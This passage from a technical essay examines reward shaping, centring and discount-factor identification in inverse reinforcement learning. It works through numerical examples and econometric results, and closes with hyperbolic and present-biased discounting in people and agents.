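| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Bias | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The ordinary values grow roughly twentyfold as γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, although the differences between states barely change. The centred values stay small and approach the bias. Centring is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of g/(1 − γ), where g is the average reward. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so this removes exactly the part that diverges.

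Naik and colleagues test the idea on a row of seven states where the average reward is 0.25. A standard method starts with an error of roughly 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99, and must learn this offset separately for every state. Methods that estimate the average and subtract it reduce their error much faster, and their advantage is larger at the higher γ. An error of k in the estimated average shifts every centred value by k/(1 − γ), which slows learning but does not change the ranking of actions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) finds that centering improves or maintains the performance of every deep-learning algorithm it tests, and removes the harm from a large constant in the rewards.

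An observer who infers rewards at several values of γ can give them a common zero point by subtracting the average reward of the observed policy from each. This is equivalent to setting g = 0 in the average-reward formula. It removes the effect of the constant part of the potential and does not change the differences between states.

### Potentials that grow like 1/(1 − γ)

Those differences can diverge too. Let Φ = Ψ/(1 − γ), where Ψ varies from state to state but does not depend on γ. The shaping term becomes

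(Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s))/(1 − γ) − Ψ(s′).

The fraction is undiscounted shaping, which cannot change a long-run average however large it is. The term −Ψ(s′) does not shrink as the discount factor approaches 1. It lowers each policy's gain by the long-run average of Ψ under that policy, so it can change which policy has the highest gain.

In the two-place world with a true reward of 0.5 for each step that ends at y, setting Ψ(x) = 0 and Ψ(y) = 1 at γ = 0.9 gives the shaped reward that earlier reversed a patient planner's preference.

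| γ | Stay at x | Move from x to y | Stay at y | Move from y to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99.5 | −0.5 | −100 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 999.5 | −0.5 | −1,000 |

In every row, an agent with that row's discount factor prefers y, but an average-reward planner prefers x, because staying at x averages 0 and staying at y averages −0.5. Inferring the reward at a γ closer to 1 does not remove this disagreement.

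Shaping adds γΦ(y) to the reward when the agent moves to y, subtracts (1 − γ)Φ(y) for each further step there, and subtracts Φ(y) when the agent leaves. For an agent that discounts at γ, the discounted sum of these amounts is exactly zero. An average-reward planner ignores the amounts on arrival and departure because they occur only once, but it counts the per-step subtraction for as long as the agent stays. If Φ(y) grows like 1/(1 − γ), this subtraction stays the same size as γ approaches 1. If Φ(y) grows more slowly, shaping is harmless in the limit. For example, when Φ(y) is proportional to 1/√(1 − γ), the per-step subtraction is proportional to √(1 − γ), which vanishes.

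Such potentials can come from an ordinary modelling choice. For the agent that chose y 80% of the time, setting the reward for staying put to zero gave a reward of 1.39/(1 − γ) for moving to y and −1.39/(1 − γ) for moving back. These rewards consist entirely of undiscounted shaping, so every policy has a gain of zero. An average-reward planner given them ranks the two places equally, whether the observer assumed γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.999. Centering the rewards doesn't change this, because their average is already zero.

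The rule that choosing x has zero reward involves a potential of the same size, but under this rule the potential is equal in both places. The inferred reward for choosing y is 1.39 at every γ, and an average-reward planner correctly prefers y. An observer who plans to use the inferred reward without discounting can therefore test an anchor first by inferring the reward at two or three values of γ. If the rewards for one-off moves grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the anchor has converted recurring rewards into one-off rewards, which the average criterion will ignore.

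### Undiscounted shaping can change a Blackwell-optimal choice

Since undiscounted shaping leaves every gain unchanged, average-optimal policies stay average-optimal, but the Blackwell-optimal choice can change.

An agent chooses once between two streams, each of which then gives a reward of 2 per period forever. Entering the left stream gives a reward of 1, and entering the right gives 0. The left stream's return is exactly 1 higher at every γ, so choosing it is Blackwell optimal. We then add a shaping term with potential Φ = 5 on the right stream and 0 elsewhere.

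| | Left: on entry, then per period | Right: on entry, then per period | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 1 |
| Shaped for the agent's own γ | 1, then 2 | 5γ, then 2 − 5(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Undiscounted shaping | 1, then 2 | 5, then 2 | −4 |

Undiscounted shaping makes the right stream worth 4 more at every γ, so a Blackwell-optimal agent switches to it, even though both streams still have an average reward of 2.

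Compared with proper shaping, the undiscounted version omits a penalty of 5(1 − γ) at every step on the right. This penalty is 0.05 per step at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.999, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. For an agent that stays on the right forever, the discounted total is 5 at every γ, because the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ) and 5(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − γ) = 5.

The same calculation works for any policy. From state s, undiscounted shaping changes the discounted value by

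−Φ(s) + (1 − γ)E[ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ].

The second part is a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent will visit. As γ approaches 1, this average approaches the long-run average of Φ under the policy. If all gain-optimal policies visit the states in the same long-run proportions from each starting state, the long-run average is the same for all of them. Shaping then shifts their biases by equal amounts, so it cannot change which policy has the highest bias.

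Under this condition, shaping leaves the Blackwell-optimal choice unchanged as long as gain and bias determine it. When two policies tie on both, a difference of order 1 − γ decides between them, which shaping can change. In the earlier example, one route to a final state paid 2 at once, and the other paid 1 at once and 1 a period later. Every policy ends in the same state for ever, so the long-run proportions are equal. A potential of 5 on the state halfway along the slower route makes that route pay 6 and then −4. Its value is then 6 − 4γ, which exceeds 2 at every γ below 1, so the Blackwell-optimal choice moves from the faster route to the slower.

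Queueing theory has a published case that fits the same pattern as the invented example of the two streams. A gatekeeper decides whether to admit each customer to a queue, earns a reward for each one admitted and pays a holding cost that depends on how many are in the system. *Bias optimality in controlled queueing systems* (Haviv and Puterman, 1998) shows that at most two admission limits can have the highest gain, and that when there are two, the larger has the higher bias. *A note on bias optimality in controlled queueing systems* (Lewis and Puterman, 2000) confirms their conjecture that the smaller limit has the higher bias if the gatekeeper earns the reward when the customer's service is finished.

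Postponing the payment is undiscounted shaping with a potential equal to minus the reward times the number of customers present. The shaping subtracts the reward when a customer enters and adds it back on completion. The larger limit keeps more customers in the system on average, so shaping lowers the bias more under that limit than under the smaller one. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, likewise describe the bias as implicitly capturing discounting, although its definition has no discount factor.

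Such reversals should be rare between separate streams, because if payments can be any real numbers, two streams will rarely have exactly equal incomes. The two saving paths at the fork do have equal incomes, but they lead to the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to each and cannot reverse the choice between them. The tasks exposed to reversals are those that can end in more than one way, such as in success or failure, because every policy in them has a gain of zero. An observer who knows the reward only up to undiscounted shaping can assign any potentials to the two final states, and so can reverse the Blackwell-optimal choice.

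### Bounded shaping in a connected world

The damaging potentials in the two-place table required rewards close to 1,000 for single moves. An observer who knows that rewards are moderate can rule out those potentials. The bound that follows does not appear to have been published, but it takes a few lines to derive.

Suppose that the world is deterministic, that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, and that every shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) lies between −B and B. For example, the bound holds with B = 2 if both the true and the inferred rewards lie between −1 and 1.

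The potential itself cannot exceed B/(1 − γ) in size. For any possible step from s to s′, the size of Φ(s) is at most B plus γ times the size of Φ(s′). Applied to the state with the largest potential in size, this gives

max|Φ| ≤ B + γ max|Φ|, and so max|Φ| ≤ B/(1 − γ).

Next, split the change in potential over a single step:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

In absolute value, the bracket is at most B by assumption, and the last term is at most B by the previous line. The potentials before and after a step therefore differ by at most 2B, and any two potentials in the world differ by at most 2BD. These bounds hold for every γ below 1, so the differences stay bounded as γ approaches 1. The potentials can still diverge together, as they must when the shaping term is a fixed nonzero constant.

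Near γ = 1 the true limit is about half as large. Let M be the highest potential and m the lowest. Each step of a route up from the lowest to the highest gains at most B + (1 − γ)M, and each step of a route back down loses at most B − (1 − γ)m. Adding the two routes gives

(M − m) × (1 − D(1 − γ)/2) ≤ BD,

so the spread is at most about BD once D(1 − γ) is small.

The closest published results bound related quantities. Jenner and colleagues consider a world where every state lies within N steps of a state in which the agent can stay put. If shaping terms are at most C in size, their argument limits the potential to C(N + 1/(1 − γ))/γᴺ, after a sign correction to a denominator in the printed formula. This limit also covers the constant part of the potential, so it diverges as γ approaches 1. Dai and Walter quote a result from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that is closer in form. If rewards lie between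 0 and r_max, the best attainable totals from two states differ by at most r_max × D, because an agent in the worse state can travel to the better one and loses at most r_max per step on the way. Shaping terms between −B and B have a range of 2B, so the bound becomes 2BD.

In the result that Dai and Walter quote, D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the best route. With this definition of D, the bound on potentials also holds in stochastic environments, if B limits the average shaping term for each action. D can then be large even when there are few states. In Dai and Walter's two-state example, a move succeeds 5% of the time, so D is 20.

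For any planner that uses a discount factor between γ and 1, or doesn't discount at all, the leftover term differs between two states by at most 2BD(1 − γ). In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent moves one square at a time, D is 18. With B = 2, the spread of the potentials is at most 72, so the leftover term differs between two states by at most 72(1 − γ).

| γ used for the inference | Largest difference in the leftover term, per step |
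|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 0.072 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0072 |

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gains of two policies can differ by at most 2, and the bound guarantees nothing at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.999, it guarantees that a policy whose true gain exceeds another's by more than 0.072 per step stays ahead.

The true reward has to exceed the leftover, because even a small leftover determines any comparison in which the true reward is smaller. If the true reward is zero everywhere, the leftover determines every comparison, however close γ is to 1. The bound is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in γ is small enough. Their distance divides each reward by its own size, so a leftover of 0.0072 on top of a true reward of zero counts as much as one of 7.2.

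The better policy's lead must also be in true reward per step. Suppose a planner with γ′ = 0.999 uses a reward inferred at γ = 0.99 in the same grid. The leftover shaping term can favour the wrong policy by up to 0.009 × 72 = 0.65 per step, or up to 648 over the planner's discounted future. A single true reward of 1 cannot offset that, so the bound does not guarantee the right choice when that choice depends on a one-off reward.

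The observer does not know the true differences between policies' gains, but shaping changes each difference by at most 2BD(1 − γ). If one policy's gain exceeds another's by more than that under the inferred reward, it must also be higher under the true reward. In the grid at γ = 0.999, she can therefore discard every policy whose inferred gain is more than 0.072 below the best. For this she needs a soft-optimal agent with a known λ, whose choices leave no ambiguity beyond shaping, and a limit on the size of the rewards that comes from outside the data.

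## Can the discount factor be learned along with the reward?

So far the observer has either known the agent's discount factor or assumed one. If she watches only one agent in one known world, she can't infer both the discount factor and the reward from the agent's choices unless she restricts what the reward may look like.

### Every discount factor fits

For any γ and any value function, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that reproduces the observed policy, so an observer can try a γ of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 and get a perfect fit each time. In econometrics, Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to John Rust in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. It also applies to soft-optimal agents, because the model of these agents obeys the same equations as the dynamic discrete choice model, as Kang proves.

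Fixing an anchor in each state doesn't help identify the discount factor γ. It leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the policy supplies independent numbers, so for any γ, some set of rewards fits the policy exactly. In their August 2026 survey of the field, Rawat and Rust still describe the discount factor as often assumed known. Abbring and Daljord give 0.95 as a typical choice.

Behaviour still doesn't determine γ when the reward depends only on the current state, even though that leaves one unknown per state. Under this choice rule, the odds between two actions depend only on the discounted value of where they lead, so γ enters only through the product γv. An observer who halves γ can double v and adjust the rewards to predict the same behaviour. In the two-place world, where the agent chooses y 80% of the time, a reward of 1.39/γ for being at y explains the behaviour at any γ above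 0. That reward is 1.54 at γ = 0.9 and 2.77 at γ = 0.5.

She needs one more fact, such as that two particular states pay the same. Write w for γv, and suppose that the agent's choices determine w up to a constant. The reward in state s is then

f(s) = λ log π(a|s) − E[w(s′)] + w(s)/γ,

which comes out the same for every action a. Setting f equal in the two states gives a linear equation in 1/γ, so at most one γ remains, provided that w differs between them. Roughly speaking, a goal attracts the agent less from further away, and how fast the attraction fades between equally pleasant places shows how much the agent discounts.

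### When the observer knows the payments

Even if the observer knows the whole reward function but not γ, a strict optimiser's policy can at best narrow γ to a range. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, gives an algorithm that finds every range of γ for which a given policy is optimal. As γ rises, the optimal policy changes in one state at a time, so the algorithm only has to compare the observed policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. In the paper's four-state example, the optimal policy is reported to change at γ = 0.38 and 0.91, but the printed rewards and transitions give about 0.25 and 0.46.

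A soft-optimal agent's behaviour reveals more about its discount factor. At the fork with λ = 1, the log-odds of spending over taking the bonus are 2 − γ/(1 − γ). If the agent spends 67% of the time and takes the bonus 24% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so γ must be 0.5.

In practice an observer is more likely to know payments in money than in reward. She can still infer γ if she assumes that reward is proportional to money. She first uses the odds between saving with and without the bonus to work out how much reward a unit of money brings, then uses the odds between spending and the bonus to work out γ. But her estimate of γ depends on the assumption. Suppose that the agent values each payment at its square root and has γ = 0.9. Its log-odds of spending over the bonus are (1.73 − 1) − 9 × (1.41 − 1), or about −3. The observer who assumes proportionality solves 2 − γ/(1 − γ) = −3 and gets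 γ = 0.83. She has mistaken the agent's diminishing returns for impatience, and infers an interest rate of 20% when the true one is 11%.

Abbring and Daljord report two results relevant to this approach. Komarova and colleagues (2018) proved that a suitable formula for the reward can determine γ uniquely. Norets and Tang found that γ is no longer unique if the hidden shocks that make the agent's behaviour look random may follow a distribution other than the assumed one. With almost no assumptions about the shocks, every γ fits the behaviour again.

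The same caution applies to algorithms that fit the reward and γ together. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues describe one by Giwa and colleagues, which adjusts both to make the observed choices more likely until it reaches a local optimum. With an unrestricted reward, the best attainable fit is the same at every γ. If the algorithm selects one γ over another, that must therefore be because of the form the programmer allows the reward to take or where the search happens to stop.

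### Circumstances that change only the future

Economists prefer to look for two situations that give the same immediate reward but have different future prospects. A myopic agent would treat them alike, so any difference in behaviour is evidence about γ. The assumption that the immediate rewards are equal is called an exclusion restriction.

Suppose a factory owner decides each month whether to keep a machine or replace it. Machines A and B run equally well this month. Next month A will be in good condition, in which the owner replaces a machine 10% of the time, and B will be worn, in which she replaces it 50% of the time. Replacement always costs the same and leads to a new machine, so its value is the same whatever the old machine's condition. In a soft-optimal model, having a machine in a given state is worth −λ log π(replace) more than replacing it. Next month, having A will therefore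 be worth λ log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61λ, more than having B. If the owner replaces A 9% of the time this month and B 30% of the time, her log-odds of keeping A are higher by 1.47. Because the machines run equally well this month, this gap reflects only next month's difference in value, discounted by γ. So 1.47λ = γ × 1.61λ, which gives γ = 0.91.

Abbring and Daljord derive the general condition. Let action k have the same immediate reward in states s₁ and s₂, and let the anchor's reward be zero everywhere. Then

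ℓ(s₁) − ℓ(s₂) = γ × (D(s₁) − D(s₂)),

where ℓ(s) is the log-odds of k against the anchor, and D(s) is the expected value of the next state after k minus its expected value after the anchor, in units of λ. The observer computes these values from the anchor equation given earlier, so γ is the only unknown.

This equation can have more than one solution, because D also depends on γ. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the agent chooses k 50% of the time in s₁ and 49% of the time in s₂. That difference fits both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95, or interest rates of 194% and 5%, because the agent could be putting a small weight on a difference in prospects of 0.12 or a large weight on a difference of 0.04. Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord with showing that restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor, but Abbring and Daljord prove a weaker result.

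They do prove that the solutions are isolated points, with finitely many below any limit short of 1. This holds as long as the agent's odds differ between the two states, or the prospects differ even for a nearly myopic agent. They also prove that at most ρ values of γ fit if today's choice between k and the anchor stops mattering once the agent has taken the anchor action ρ more times in a row. For the machines, ρ is 1 because replacing next month leads to a new machine whatever the owner does now, so 0.91 is the only answer. If several values remain, a second exclusion restriction will usually eliminate the false ones, because the true γ has to satisfy both. A model in which people overweight the present has two unknown discount factors and needs at least two such restrictions, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

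An exclusion restriction, unlike a bare anchor, can conflict with the data. Suppose an observer of the two-place world assumes that staying put has zero reward and that moving has the same penalty in both directions. The agent's log-odds of moving are 1.39 at x and −1.39 at y, so the left-hand side is 2.77. The right-hand side is −2.77γ/(1 − γ), which is never positive, so no γ fits and the observer has to give up one of her assumptions.

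Abbring and Daljord describe field studies that rely on this kind of reasoning. In one, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) studied Medicare Part D, the American public insurance for prescription drugs. In their data, patients pay 25% of each extra dollar of drug spending while their total for the year is between $275 and $2,510, and then pay the full price up to $5,726. A myopic patient cuts back only after passing the $2,510 limit, while a patient who looks ahead cuts back earlier if she is close to the limit late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to her at two spending totals below the limit. That is doubtful if patients who have already spent more are sicker and need the drug more.

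Rossi (2018) studied a petrol loyalty scheme in which customers bought more often as their points approached the threshold for a reward. The increase is evidence about γ if points don't change what a tank of petrol is worth today. If customers enjoy getting close to a target, an observer who inferred γ from the increase would misjudge it.

### Choices before a deadline

When there is a deadline, researchers can learn γ without an exclusion restriction, because the last decision depends only on immediate rewards. They can learn the rewards from the final period and then γ from the period before. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of sales staff's pay by Chung and colleagues (2014), which follows this idea.

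Two periods are enough to learn the discount factor along with the reward only if there is an anchor. Suppose that in the two-place world staying at y gives a reward of 2 and every other step gives 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and that no further reward comes after the last decision.

| Decisions left | Chooses y when at x | Chooses y when at y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |

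From the row with one decision left, the observer learns how much better it is to choose y than x from each place. With two decisions left, the log-odds of choosing y are 1.29 higher than with one left. This increase equals γ(c + 1.43), where c is the reward for moving from y to x minus the reward for staying at x. If she knows from an anchor that c is zero, γ is 0.9. If she doesn't know c, γ = 0.5 with c = 1.15 fits just as well as γ = 0.9 with c = 0.

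The observer can separate γ from c by using the third decision from the end, where the log-odds exceed their final level by γ(c + 1.79) = 1.61. Subtracting the earlier equation from this one removes c and leaves 0.32 = 0.36γ, so γ is 0.9. The method works only if the rewards stay the same over time and the preference for y differs between the two places. It also needs a lot of data. With three decisions left, the agent at x chooses y 83% of the time, and the false explanation with γ = 0.5 predicts 81%. Even if the observer knew everything else exactly, she would need more than a thousand observations of that choice to tell the two explanations apart with any confidence.

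### Two agents with the same reward

An observer who already knows some agents' discount factors can use them to work out the reward. At the fork, the log-odds of spending over the bonus are u + dγ/(1 − γ) when λ = 1, where u is again the extra up-front pay from spending and d is the extra later income. For example, two agents with the same reward might have log-odds of 1 at γ = 0.5 and −7 at γ = 0.9. The observer solves u + d = 1 and u + 9d = −7 to get the true values, u = 2 and d = −1. With only one agent, she would have one equation and could not separate u from d.

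Cao and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 2. If two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different known discount factors or transition functions, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two situations are different enough. The formal version of "different enough" is that the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

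holds only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Ẽ is the expectation under the second agent's transitions.

When the agents share their transitions, a simpler condition is sufficient: the only functions whose expected next value is the same for every action, in every state, are constants. To see why, rearrange the equation as

w(s) − w̃(s) = E[ γw(s′) − γ̃w̃(s′) ].

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of γw − γ̃w̃ can't either. By the condition, γw − γ̃w̃ equals some constant c everywhere. Its expected value is also c, so w − w̃ = c. Substituting w̃ = w − c gives (γ − γ̃)w = (1 − γ̃)c. Since γ and γ̃ differ, w is constant, as required.

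The condition fails if part of the world changes in a way the agent can't influence. For example, if the state includes the season, any function of the season has the same expected next value whatever the agent does. The behaviour of two agents with different patience then can't show whether they like summer, because a reward for summer doesn't affect any choice.

Even when the theorem applies, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues note that this depends on how well conditioned the linear equations are. At the fork, d is the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in γ/(1 − γ). For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the divisor is 8, so an error of 0.1 in the log-odds shifts d by only 0.0125. For 0.5 and 0.51, the divisor is 0.041, and the same error shifts d by 2.45, more than twice its true size. But agents with very different discount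 factors are hard to measure. The agent with γ = 0.9 spends about once in 1,500 visits, so estimating its log-odds to within about 0.1 takes about 150,000 visits.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a randomly generated world with 10 states and 5 actions, using two agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. Their program matched the policy almost perfectly when it used only the first agent, but it got the reward wrong. When it used both agents, it recovered the reward up to a constant from each of six random starting points, with errors roughly ten times smaller. They gave the program the exact policies and two widely separated discount factors, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary data.

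### When the two discount factors are unknown

The assumption that two people have the same reward and known discount factors is a strong one. Their tastes may differ as well as their patience, and an observer rarely has an independent measure of either person's γ. Abbring and Daljord point out that estimates vary substantially between settings and populations, so she can't just use one from another study.

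If she assumes the wrong pair, she can't discover the mistake from the agents' behaviour, because each row below exactly reproduces both agents' choices between spending and the bonus.

| γ assumed for the agent that mostly spends | γ assumed for the agent that mostly saves | Extra up-front pay from spending (u) | Extra later income from spending (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.9 (true) | 2 | −1 |
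| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −8 | 1 |

In the last row, she mistakes the spender for the patient agent and the other for the impatient one. She therefore concludes that spending brings an immediate loss of 8 and a better income later. Both agents' choices are consistent with her account.

The problem isn't special to the fork. Let two agents with the same transitions and λ have true discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and true values V₁ and V₂, and let the observer assume any two different factors γ̂₁ and γ̂₂. She looks for values v₁ and v₂ that satisfy

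v₁ − v₂ = V₁ − V₂ and γ̂₁v₁ − γ̂₂v₂ = γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂.

In each state these are two linear equations in two unknowns, and they have a solution whenever γ̂₁ and γ̂₂ differ. If she puts v₁ and v₂ into the reward formula, both agents get the same reward, which explains both policies. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, two agents' behaviour never determines their discount factors.

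Observing more agents can help identify the discount factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but each have their own unknown γ. They assume the reward depends only on the state the expert enters, a stronger restriction than in the argument above. They show that with the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that explains all the experts, or exactly one, which need not be the true reward.

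Yao and colleagues tested this in three small worlds. In one, experts weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. In another, they chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in the third they risked falling off a cliff. Using exact policies from three experts, Yao and colleagues tried discount factors at intervals of 0.01 and found a reward that fitted all three experts only at the true values. With two experts in the first world, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted some reward. About 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on their measure. Rawat and Rust summarise the paper as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. The experiments support that claim for three experts in these three designed worlds, but the two-expert case shows that it doesn't hold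 in general.

Yao and colleagues also offer two algorithms for fitting the reward and the discount factors together. Both have an outer search over discount factors and an inner step that finds a reward for each candidate set. Trying every combination for three experts would take a million inner steps, so the outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new candidate. In the first world, this search needed fewer than 100 inner steps.

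The first algorithm extends Ng and Russell's linear-programming method to several strict optimisers. A direct extension can give several experts the same γ, which can't be right if they behave differently. Yao and colleagues avoid this by finding the states where the policies can be told apart and maximising the smallest advantage of the experts' actions there. In the first world, the algorithm returned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were wrong but in the right order, and the reward's average error on new tasks was only 0.009. The second algorithm, for soft-optimal experts, had an average error of 0.21 in that world because it got the reward of one state wrong. Both algorithms had errors of 0.04 or less in the other two worlds.

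An experimenter may be able to use one person instead of several, by having that person play the fork repeatedly and varying the chance p that the game continues after each period. If the player treats the risk of stopping like any other discount, the effective discount factor is pδ, where δ is the player's own and p is known. Two values of p aren't enough to determine δ, for the same reason that two agents aren't. Three values give three equations for u, d and δ, which have a single solution unless d is zero.

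## People who do not discount exponentially

The methods so far assume that an agent weighs the future using a single discount factor, which may not be true of people. When people in experiments choose between money now and money later, the discount rate that fits their choices usually falls as the delay gets longer.

### What the experiments find

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want after a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 right away. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who discounted exponentially and wanted $20 after a month would have wanted about $470 after a year.

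Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), usually fits such answers better than a constant rate does. But it fits Thaler's medians poorly, because k would have to be 4 per year for the first answer, 2.3 for the second and 0.57 for the third. Economists often prefer a simpler set of weights, 1 for the present and bγᵗ for every later period, with b below 1. This model, called present bias, puts all the extra impatience between now and the next period. If we choose b and γ to match Thaler's first two answers, the formula predicts that people would want about $400,000 after ten years.

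Experimenters have also found preference reversals in people and pigeons. The same person may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Experimenters usually ask people both questions on the same day, so the answers don't show that anyone would switch to the $100 once the 30 days had passed.

Some of the evidence for falling rates has other explanations. Across published studies, the estimated rate falls as the delay gets longer, but the trend disappears if we leave out studies with delays of a year or less. Daniel Read (2001) compared a 24-month delay with the three 8-month delays that make it up. The three short delays had roughly equal rates, but together they implied more discounting than the single long one. People may therefore discount more when a delay is divided into parts, whether or not they are more impatient about the near future. People also discount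 small sums more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses, so no single discount function fits all their choices. Choices between sums of money are also only indirect evidence of how people weigh later experiences, since they needn't spend the money the day they get it.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to make hypothetical choices about money. Americans, for example, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Later questions tested for five anomalies, and 54% of people showed at least one. A person showed present bias if she chose the smaller sum now over the larger sum in a year, but the larger sum in two years over the smaller sum in one year. Present bias was one of the four main anomalies, whose rates ranged from 13.8% to 40.1%, so most people didn't show it. The test can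 miss a bias that wears off within days, because its shortest delay was a year.

Ruggeri and colleagues found that differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in overall discounting and 8% of the variation in present bias, so an observer learns little about a person's discounting from their nationality. They found much steeper discounting of gains where inflation was very high, but people there need not be more impatient, because money paid in a year's time buys less.

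### Why only exponential discounting is consistent over time

Robert Strotz pointed out in 1955 that anyone who discounts non-exponentially will sometimes want to abandon her own plans. Suppose that she weights each reward by d(t), where t is its delay from the present moment and d(0) = 1. She is then indifferent between a reward of d(1) now and a reward of 1 next period. Seen from n periods earlier, the same two rewards are worth d(n)d(1) and d(n + 1). If those numbers differ, a slight change to one of the rewards gives a pair that she ranks one way in advance and the other way when the time comes. To rule this out, we need

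d(n + 1) = d(1) × d(n) for every n,

and so d(n) = d(1)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1).

If a person weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t), a reward one period away counts half as much as an immediate one, but a reward 31 periods away counts 31/32 as much as one 30 periods away. She therefore expects to be patient later, but is impatient when the time comes.

The argument assumes that the delay is always measured from the present. If it is measured from a fixed date instead, hyperbolic weights cause no inconsistency. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a well-known example. A reward may disappear at any moment, at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. The longer it lasts, the lower she thinks the rate is. If her initial beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution, the chance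 that the reward survives until time t is 1/(1 + t/c)ᵐ, where c and m describe those beliefs. With m = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbola. She grows more patient as time passes, but she could foresee this from the start, so she never has a reason to break a plan.

### The gym example

Skalse and Abate illustrate the inconsistency with an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. After buying, it can exercise, for a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30, or it can go home, again for a reward of 0. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

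At the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

The behaviour of an agent that does not discount exponentially depends on how it treats its own later choices, as well as on its reward and discount functions. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that differ in this respect.

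| Agent | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Makes the best plan at each step, and assumes it will keep to it | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Takes the best action given what it will really do later | Goes home without buying |

All three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality if the agent discounts exponentially. With the gym's rewards, an exponential discounter buys a membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59 and otherwise stays away, so none would buy and then go home. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive agent do this has to conclude that the agent likes buying memberships or likes leaving gyms.

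A resolute agent may need to keep track of time, because its choice in a given state can depend on when it arrives there. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 at once and a reward of 3 one step later. If the choice comes at the start, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so the agent takes the 2. If it comes two steps in, the resolute agent still discounts rewards from the start, so the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4 and it waits for the 3.

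A sophisticated agent may be indifferent between two later options once it reaches them, while its earlier self strongly prefers one. The value to the earlier self of reaching that choice then depends on how the later self breaks the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that the later self chooses among its best options with equal probability, which gives every action a single value.

An observer could tell a naive gym-goer from a sophisticated one by offering a contract that forces the buyer to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it at the start, while the naive agent would pay nothing extra because it expects to exercise anyway. In a classroom version of this test, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students on an executive course at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. Many chose deadlines before the end of term,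 although these could only restrict them. That suggests some self-knowledge, but few spaced their deadlines evenly, and the rest did worse in the course. People may well fall between the naive and sophisticated types.

### What naive and sophisticated behaviour identifies

Skalse and Abate give each agent the same kind of noise as a Boltzmann-rational agent to see what an observer can infer. With β = 1, the naive agent buys 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent buys 27% of the time. Once they have bought, both exercise 27% of the time.

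As with exponential discounting, these frequencies leave one number per state undetermined. Skalse and Abate prove that naive behaviour determines the reward up to "naive potential shaping", meaning a change to the reward that shifts a naive agent's values for all actions in each state s by the same amount Φ(s). They define sophisticated shaping the same way, using the sophisticated agent's values, and prove the matching result for sophisticated behaviour.

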